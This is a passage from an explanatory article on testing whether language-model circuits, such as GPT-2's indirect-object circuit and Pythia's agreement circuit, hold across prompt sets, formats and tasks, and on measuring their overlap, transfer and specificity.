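In GPT-2 small, the representative prompts were "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" and "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The circuits for both prompts used head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers that copy the answer. But the combined signals reaching that head at the last token pointed in partly opposite directions for the two prompts.

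Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the signals based on examples of text in which they were strong. On the Jack and Kelly prompt, four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and the name mover responded to that mark. Other examples in which this signal was strong include the second of two variables in computer code. On the Justin and Daniel prompt, the answer is the first name, so this cue wouldn't work. The circuit instead used broader signals about parallel or repeated structure.

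The labels are the weakest part of this account. When a second language model checked a large sample of signals, the description fitted a signal's strongest examples significantly better than random examples for only 63% of signals from GPT-2 small and 31% from Gemma. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. The comparison also relies on one prompt from each family, and the two prompts differ in opening, place and object as well as name order.

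Transfer tests by Rai and colleagues provide another check on the two families in GPT-2 small. With direct patching, the ABBA circuit scored 0.87 on its own prompts but only 0.54 on BABA prompts. The BABA circuit scored 0.94 on its own prompts and 0.93 on ABBA prompts. The ABBA circuit therefore lacks something the model uses for BABA prompts, which fits the idea of an extra cue for the second item. But because the BABA circuit works well on both, the clean split between the families doesn't show that the model has two entirely separate ways of doing the task.

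### Why different circuits may share a mechanism

Circuits can differ because the prompts need slightly different preparation before the same computation. Franco and colleagues compared two of Pythia's prompt families, one in which people are "working at" a place and one in which they are "commuting to" it. The representative circuits matched closely, with many of the same heads receiving similar signals. One difference was that the second circuit used a head to mark the last "to" as the one that introduces the recipient. Prompts in the first family have only one "to", so the model doesn't need to make this distinction. The two families are distinct, but the difference looks more like an extra step than another way of choosing the name.

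Franco and colleagues also separated the families more clearly by comparing signals, which give more detail, than by comparing only which heads took part. In the multilingual model mGPT, the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of IOI used mostly the same components, so comparing heads alone would suggest one circuit for all four languages. Comparing signals would suggest several, because the signals divided the prompts first by name order and then, within each order, by language.

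Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026) found a similar case in copying. The circuits for tokens of different frequencies were structurally distinct, but they shared a core that was sufficient for the task. So a prompt set with both common and rare words could give different circuits even if the model has no separate mechanism for rare words.

A more radical possibility is that many circuits can do the same task on the same prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for such alternatives with a method that learns which connections to keep. It tests a selection by setting every other connection to zero, whereas most circuit studies use activations from another prompt. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for using the same connections:

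$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{size}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{left out}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{reuse}}$$

The search makes this total as small as possible. The first term penalises a circuit that does the task badly, and the second penalises a large circuit. The third penalises a circuit if the connections left out of it can do the task on their own, and the last penalises reuse of the earlier circuit. The λ's set the weight of each penalty.

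The search found two IOI circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 connections (a Jaccard index of 4.1%), about twice the 46 expected from two random selections of those sizes. A longer search produced 20 good circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them shrank as more were found. One circuit had three connections, and none was essential, because the search could exclude any one of them and still find a good circuit.

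This is strong evidence against treating a circuit as the only part of the model that can do a task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also argues that such alternatives are part of the model's normal operation, not just backups that start working when something breaks, but the evidence for that is weaker. When the first circuit is removed, the rest of the model still contains 93% of the second circuit's connections, yet its accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give. So the second circuit can do the task when everything else is turned off, but most of it can't when the rest of the model is running without the first circuit.

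Either the 96 shared connections are crucial or the other connections outweigh what remains of the second circuit. In both cases, the intact model doesn't necessarily rely on a circuit that works in isolation. The accuracy test is also lenient. It only checks which of two names has the higher probability, so a circuit could pass without reproducing the model's logit difference.

The result still matters when comparing groups of prompts, because if one prompt set supports several circuits, finding different circuits for two sets doesn't establish that the model handles them differently. But the usual methods don't select among those circuits at random. When Rai and colleagues split the prompts for one variant in half and found a circuit for each half, the circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.58, whereas the 4.1% came from a search that deliberately avoided reuse.

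### What can separate the two explanations

The overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether they do the same thing. These four comparisons all come from Llama-3.1 8B in the study by Rai and colleagues.

| Prompts compared | Jaccard index | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of two numbers and sums of three | 0.36 | Both ways |
| IOI with names and IOI with letters | 0.38 | Neither way |
| The least similar pair of sequence-completion variants | 0.40 | Both ways |
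| IOI with three people and IOI with an extra sentence | 0.47 | Neither way |

The two arithmetic circuits overlap least, but they are interchangeable. Both score 0.90 on sums of three numbers and 0.93 on sums of two. The two harder IOI circuits overlap most, yet they fail on each other's prompts. Over all 136 comparisons, the median overlap index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. It was lower, at 0.45, only for pairs that failed both ways.

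Functional transfer is therefore more informative than overlap. If each circuit works on its own group of prompts but fails on the other group, it probably lacks something needed for the other group. This is evidence that the model processes the two groups differently, whereas a low Jaccard index may only reflect differences in connections that have little effect.

Successful transfer is less conclusive, because a circuit that has merged two mechanisms also transfers to both groups, as happened with the mixture of arithmetic and entity binding. Rai and colleagues knew from the single-task circuits that the two mechanisms had been merged. Someone who starts with a mixed prompt set has no such circuits, so they need to split the prompts first and test whether smaller, separate circuits are possible.

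The best way to decide whether a model handles two groups of prompts differently is to intervene on the step that supposedly differs. In GPT-2 small, the proposed difference is that the model uses a signal for the second item in a pair on BABA prompts. Researchers could remove this signal from the input to the name mover on prompts of both orders. If the model uses it only on BABA prompts, the logit difference should fall on those and hardly change on ABBA prompts. Removing the broader structural signals should lower the logit difference on ABBA prompts and hardly change it on BABA prompts. Franco and colleagues have shown that removing signals found by ACC++ often affects IOI performance much more than removing random ones. The comparison between orders proposed here would extend that test.

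Patching can also test whether the model uses the same step on two groups of prompts. For example, a head might pass on the position of the repeated name in both groups. If so, taking its output from a prompt where the repeated name comes first and inserting it into one where that name comes second should shift the model's preference in the predicted direction in both groups. If the shift appears in only one group, the head probably has a different role in each circuit. A weak effect is harder to interpret because backup heads can compensate for the change.

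Even after these tests, two researchers may count mechanisms differently. On both families of prompts, GPT-2 small ends by using a name mover to copy a name, but it seems to select that name using different cues. A researcher asking whether the model copies the answer would count one mechanism, while a researcher asking how it selects the name would count two. A study that reports several mechanisms should therefore state which step differs and show what happens when that step is changed.

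## Testing whether a circuit holds beyond the prompts it was found on

Running a circuit on another group of prompts can show whether the model handles the two groups differently and how far a claim about the circuit extends. Researchers keep the circuit exactly as they found it and measure it again on the new prompts. Searching for a new circuit on those prompts doesn't test the original, because the new circuit may work well even if the original fails.

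The table lists six changes, roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Change to the prompts | What a pass shows | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New words in the same template | The circuit isn't tied to the original words | It depends on particular words |
| A small change to the template | It tolerates different positions and neighbouring words | One step relies on the feature that changed |
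| A new template | It covers more than one sentence structure | The claim covers only the original template |
| A new format, such as words for digits | The model reuses the same parts when the input looks different | The model uses other parts, or can't do the task in this format |
| Ordinary sentences | It works on text that nobody wrote for the study | The template left out something that ordinary text requires |
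| A different task | Its parts are general-purpose | It is specific to the original task |

In the last row, the researcher often hopes for a failure. In all the other rows, the full model has to be able to do the task on the new prompts, because otherwise it has no ability for the circuit to reproduce.

### An agreement circuit, from new words to Wikipedia

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) ran most of these tests on a circuit that handles subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B. The model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The prompts used to find the circuit all had a phrase like "to the cabinet" between the subject and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors".

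The circuit has one attention head and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons respond to plural nouns at the subject. The head carries this information to the last word, where some of the other eight neurons promote the correct verb form and others suppress it.

To test the circuit, Yao and colleagues replaced its activations with those from the same sentence with the other form of the noun:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{other}}}$$

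G is the average log-probability of the original sentence's verb minus that of the other verb. It was 3.48 for the original sentences, -3.48 for their partners, and -2.30 for the originals with the circuit's activations swapped. Swapping these 19 components therefore lowered G by 5.78, while changing the noun lowered it by 6.96, so sufficiency is 83%. Sufficiency is a more lenient test than faithfulness because the rest of the model keeps running normally.

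Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new nouns, such as "lawyer" and "nurse", and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms, such as "runs" and "run", although the model's own preference was weaker for these verbs. The circuit therefore works on more than the original words, but the new nouns are only a modest extension because, like the original ones, they name people's occupations and are single tokens.

The next test changed the template slightly.

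| Change | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective before the subject | The tall guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Adjective before the other noun | The guard near the tall doctors | 86% |
| Opening word | Apparently, the guard near the doctors | 81% |
| Opening phrase | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Longer phrase in between | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
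| Adverb at the end | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

The opening phrases move the subject later in the prompt, so the circuit doesn't depend on the subject's position. With the adverb, the model still favoured the original verb by 0.56 after the swap, whereas with every other change it switched to the other verb. The adverb didn't make the task harder for the full model, whose preference for the correct verb was slightly stronger than on the original prompts (3.70).

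Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the end of the circuit may work only after a noun phrase. If so, the rest of the circuit could still work after an adverb, and a follow-up study could keep it and look for the neurons that replace those eight. A researcher who had tried only the other five changes would have missed this limit.

Sufficiency also stayed high on new templates. It was 89% for prompts such as "The guard that liked the doctor", 80% for "The guard that the doctor liked", and 78% for just "The guard".

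Transferring the circuit's activations between templates gave less even results. Inserting activations from the three longer templates into "The guard" gave 85% to 93% sufficiency, but the reverse gave only 53% to 59%. The components are the same in both directions, so a poor circuit can't explain the difference, as it could for some of the one-way transfers among the 136 comparisons by Rai and colleagues. The difference must come from the activations or from how the model uses them in the receiving sentence. One possible reason is that "guard" is both the subject and the last word of the short template, so the head doesn't have to carry information past other words.

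To test the circuit on ordinary text, Yao and colleagues took 80 sentence openings from Wikipedia, such as "The walls of the nave", and wrote a partner for each by hand. The circuit's sufficiency was 82%. Replacing its activations with averages removed 73% of the model's preference, compared with 78% on the original template.

These are good results, but the sentences are less varied than "ordinary text" implies. All 80 openings begin with "The" followed directly by the subject, like the original template, and the verb nearly always comes after a noun. The sample therefore hardly tests the weakness that the adverb exposed. The order in the first table is also only approximate, since this circuit failed after a one-word change but passed on Wikipedia text.

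A circuit may not hold for an earlier version of the same model either. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-1B already chose the right verbs in 99% of sentence pairs, but the head that contributed most to that choice was different from the one at the end of training. None of ten training runs of a smaller model had the same three leading heads after 2,000 steps as at the end. A claim about a circuit therefore applies to one trained version of a model as well as to a set of prompts.

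### Rephrased problems and altered IOI prompts

*RESCUE* (2026) tests circuits that seem to cause recurring reasoning errors in two models with about eight billion parameters each. If a circuit causes an error, disabling it should raise accuracy. To check that the circuits weren't tied to particular wording, the researchers found them on the original problems, then disabled them on rephrased versions that kept the reasoning the same. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and error type. The gains averaged 15 percentage points in Qwen3 and 46 in Llama-3.1, but ranged from 8 to 66, so a circuit may contribute much more to an error in some wordings than in others.

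Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic about whether a circuit holds when the template changes, because they found nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 small for two groups of agreement sentences. If circuits differ this much, altering one won't reliably change the model's behaviour on the whole task. Wu and colleagues suggest measuring how similar the circuits from different templates are, and trusting an intervention more when the circuits are alike.

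These results don't directly contradict those of Yao and colleagues, which come from different models. Yao and colleagues also left the rest of the model running, which can make up for what a circuit lacks on a new template, while isolating the circuit prevents this.

Isolation can also make a circuit look better than it is, as happened in an earlier study of indirect object identification (IOI). The published algorithm for IOI picks the name that doesn't repeat. For *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which this algorithm should fail because the indirect object's name also repeats. In their DoubleIO prompts both names occur twice, and in their TripleIO prompts the indirect object's name occurs three times. They then ran these prompts through the circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped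 in GPT-2 small.

| Prompts | Faithfulness of the published circuit |
|---|---|
| Original IOI | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 2.586 |

On the altered prompts, the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and the gap was widest where the indirect object's name occurred most often.

Nainani and colleagues call the explanation S2 hacking, after the label S2 for the subject's second mention. The published circuit includes the heads that detect repetition, but only at that position. Everywhere else, including at the extra mentions of Mary, the test replaces their output with an average. The isolated circuit therefore detects that John is repeated but not that Mary is, so it steers attention away from John but not from Mary. The full model detects both repetitions and does worse.

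So the circuit passed because the test had removed the information that makes these prompts difficult. The algorithm doesn't cover them, and a circuit with a faithfulness of 2.586 describes the model's behavior poorly. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the same heads and a 92% (DoubleIO) or 85% (TripleIO) overlap in connections. This is better evidence that the model reuses the circuit's parts, but it doesn't show that those parts do the same thing on the altered prompts.

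Nainani and colleagues concluded that circuits might be more general than researchers had thought. But Rai and colleagues later found that, in Llama-3.1, the circuits for two harder versions of IOI fail on each other's prompts. Zhang and colleagues also later found that the published IOI circuit for GPT-2 small matches only 15% of the model's errors, even on the original templates.

An average over a new prompt set can also hide the prompts on which a circuit does worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits by looking for the inputs on which each circuit's output differs most from the full model's.

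### Sums in digits and in words

Language models that can add 44 and 22 often can't work out "forty-four plus twenty-two". *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same 2,000 problems written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

| Format | Median accuracy | Circuit overlap with digits (Jaccard index) |
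|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Each circuit consists of the 1% of MLP units with the highest attribution scores. Two random selections of this size would have an overlap index of about 0.005, so the observed overlap is well above chance, but most of the units differ.

De Varda and colleagues needed scores that make sense even in Italian, where most of the model's answers are wrong. They therefore gave the model each problem and a version with the plus and minus signs swapped, and recorded its own answer to each. They then looked for the units responsible for its preference for one of these answers over the other, instead of for a right answer over a wrong one.

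For each problem written in words, they then added up the scores of the units in the digit circuit. A high total means the model relied heavily on the circuit it uses for digits. Correct answers had higher totals than wrong ones in every combination of model and language with at least 30 correct answers. The median correlation between the total and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian.

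The model's use of the digit circuit predicts failure better than success. Its answer was almost always wrong when it hardly used the circuit. It was more likely to be right when it did use the circuit, but it still often failed because it can make other errors, such as misreading a number word.

The circuit total reflects more than how sure the model is. In Llama-3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues compared it with other predictors of correctness, including the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure. The total still added some information in all three languages. But entropy accounted for slightly more of the variance in correctness in English (11.9% against 11.0%) and much more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%), so someone who only wants to predict errors would do better to start with entropy.

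The method also needs a format that the model is good at, since a circuit found on problems the model can't solve predicts little. The study measures which units take part but not what they compute. A pass therefore means that the model reuses parts of its digit circuit for number words, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same procedure for both.

### Moving a head's activation into another computation

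Researchers often give an attention head a role, such as "selects addition", because removing the head hurts addition, a simple classifier can identify the operation from its activation, and restoring that activation repairs the damage. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, argues that a head can meet all three conditions without carrying the operation. If it did carry the operation, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

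Quirke tested this in three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using simple problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. One head in Qwen-2.5 looked like a good candidate for performing time arithmetic. It was the main head in a set of five whose removal hurt performance on time problems much more than on other problems. Restoring its activation while the model read the prompt reversed 82% of the damage from removing it.

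When Quirke moved the head's activation from a time-addition prompt to a time-subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, which makes that answer about 3.4 times as likely. The corresponding increase was 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation, so there was no operation to transfer. The activation therefore seems to carry information about the source prompt in general, not the instruction to add. Without the control, the first result would look like a successful transfer.

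None of the tested heads produced a clean transfer. A related test used two-step problems, such as adding or subtracting two numbers and then multiplying the result by a third. A direction in Qwen's residual stream clearly distinguished addition from subtraction, but shifting activations along it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts for each direction of the swap.

These failures could also mean that the method can't detect a transfer, so Quirke tested it on states already known to be transferable. Transferring one of these states raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the operation open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation. In a small model trained for the purpose, the method could override the operation in one of three training runs, the only one that had a suitable state. The method therefore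 works in some settings, but Quirke had no positive control for the most important one, overriding an explicit instruction in a real model.

The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, with 25 problems per type. The results show that the usual evidence isn't enough to claim that a head carries an operation, though some heads may still do so. They also show that a transfer test needs a control in which there is nothing to transfer.

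### Circuits that also matter for other tasks

A circuit can pass every transfer test because it contains parts that the model needs for any text. In the extreme case, the full model is perfectly faithful on every prompt set but explains nothing. In Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues replaced the first MLP layer's output at the subject with an average. This made the correct verb much less likely, by almost the same amount on template and Wikipedia sentences. They left the layer out of their circuit because removing it damages the model so generally. Including it would probably have helped the circuit on new prompts without explaining anything about agreement.

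Researchers therefore also need to test whether a circuit is specific, meaning that it matters more for its own task than for others. Shared parts aren't necessarily a problem, since a model may use one procedure for several tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a plausible case of this in GPT-2 Medium. They compared IOI with a task in which the model must name the colour of one of three objects listed in the prompt, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter.

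The two circuits together contain 32 distinct attention heads, and 25 of them (78%) are in both. In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word and uses it to decide what to copy. In IOI, inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name. In the colour task, other heads point to the object in the question, and the inhibition heads are active but don't help.

The model got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. When Merullo and colleagues forced four heads (three inhibition heads and a negative mover head) to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This gain overstates how well the model could do by itself, because the researchers knew which colours were wrong and set the heads' attention accordingly. The change in the later heads that copy the answer is better evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours, as the account of IOI predicts, so this part of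 the circuit seems to work the same way in both tasks.

They also point out that some circuits barely overlap, such as the greater-than and IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* still questions whether shared components are good evidence of a shared algorithm, since they might just be components that every task needs. To test this, the study compared circuits in five models for six tasks, including unrelated ones such as addition and school science questions.

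For each prompt, the researchers took the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They call a circuit consistent if most of each prompt's important components belong to this set. To measure specificity, they removed circuits and compared the damage:

$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_{A}(\text{circuit of } A) - \text{average of } \Delta_{A}(\text{circuits of the other tasks})$$

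Here Δ is the drop in accuracy on task A when the researchers set a circuit to zero. If removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points and removing another task's circuit lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is only 2 points.

| Parts of the circuit | Share of a prompt's important parts that are in the task's circuit (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
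| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

These figures come from circuits found with EAP-IG. Circuits made of heads and whole layers were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their task, since removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but varied from prompt to prompt. RelP, another scoring method, gave the same contrast, with gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points.

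Whole MLP layers make up much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a layer but use different neurons in it. The other three shared components were attention heads. One mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to the relevant words in every task.

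This doesn't refute Merullo and colleagues' finding. They compared only attention heads, so shared MLP layers can't account for their 78% overlap. They also described what the shared heads do and changed some of them to check a prediction. Without such evidence, a 78% overlap might exist only because both tasks require the model to read text.

When circuits were made up of heads and whole layers, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23. Changing the scoring method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Studies that compare tasks should use the same scoring method and circuit size for every task, and include a random circuit of the same size and composition as a baseline.

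### A transfer table to copy

Rai and colleagues report their transfer results in a table with one row for each set of prompts used to find a circuit and one column for each set used to test it. The table below adds a different task, a random circuit and the full model's accuracy. All its numbers are invented. Templates A and B are two IOI templates, the circuits are the same size, and differences below 0.05 could be due to the choice of test prompts.

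| Circuit from | Template A | Template B | Ordinary sentences | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Template B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.30 | 0.06 |
| Addition | 0.02 | -0.15 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Random selection | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Full model's accuracy | 98% | 96% | 61% | 93% |

Template A's circuit scores 0.90 on new prompts from template A, so it works on prompts beyond those it was found on. On template B it scores 0.55, while B's own circuit scores 0.92. The model gets 96% of template B's prompts right, so they aren't too hard, and A's circuit must lack something that B requires. Its score of 0.40 on ordinary sentences is harder to interpret, because the model itself fails on 39% of them. The researcher should score the prompts that the model gets right separately. On addition, A's circuit scores 0.04, about the same as a randomly selected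 circuit, so it doesn't work for addition.

Template B's circuit scores 0.88 on template A, which matches A's own circuit within the margin of error. The circuits therefore transfer only from B to A, which makes B's circuit the better candidate for a general account of IOI. It also works on its own prompts, scoring 0.92. Its score on ordinary sentences overshoots at 1.30, perhaps because the test removed something that interferes with the model's performance, as in the DoubleIO prompts. The researcher should check whether the circuit makes the same errors as the model. B's circuit also fails on addition, scoring 0.06.

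The addition circuit scores only 0.35 on addition, although the model is good at it. Rai and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about mechanisms from circuits that don't explain their own data. The scores of 0.02 on template A, -0.15 on template B and 0.03 on ordinary sentences therefore don't show whether IOI and addition share a mechanism. The random selection always scores between 0.00 and 0.02, so circuit size alone doesn't explain the high scores elsewhere.

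The researcher also removes the circuit and records how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses.

| Removed circuit | Template A | Template B | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 62 | 48 | 57 |
| Random selection | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Removing A's circuit lowers performance by 62 points on template A and 48 on template B, compared with 6 and 5 for a random selection, so both templates depend on the circuit. But removing it also lowers performance on addition by 57 points, compared with 7 for a random selection, so the specificity gap is only 5 points. The circuit scored 0.04 on addition, so its components can't add on their own, but the model needs many of them to add. The researcher can say that IOI depends on these components, but not that they are specific to IOI. To find the ones that are, the researcher would need a better addition circuit, and could then remove only the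 components of A's circuit that aren't in it.
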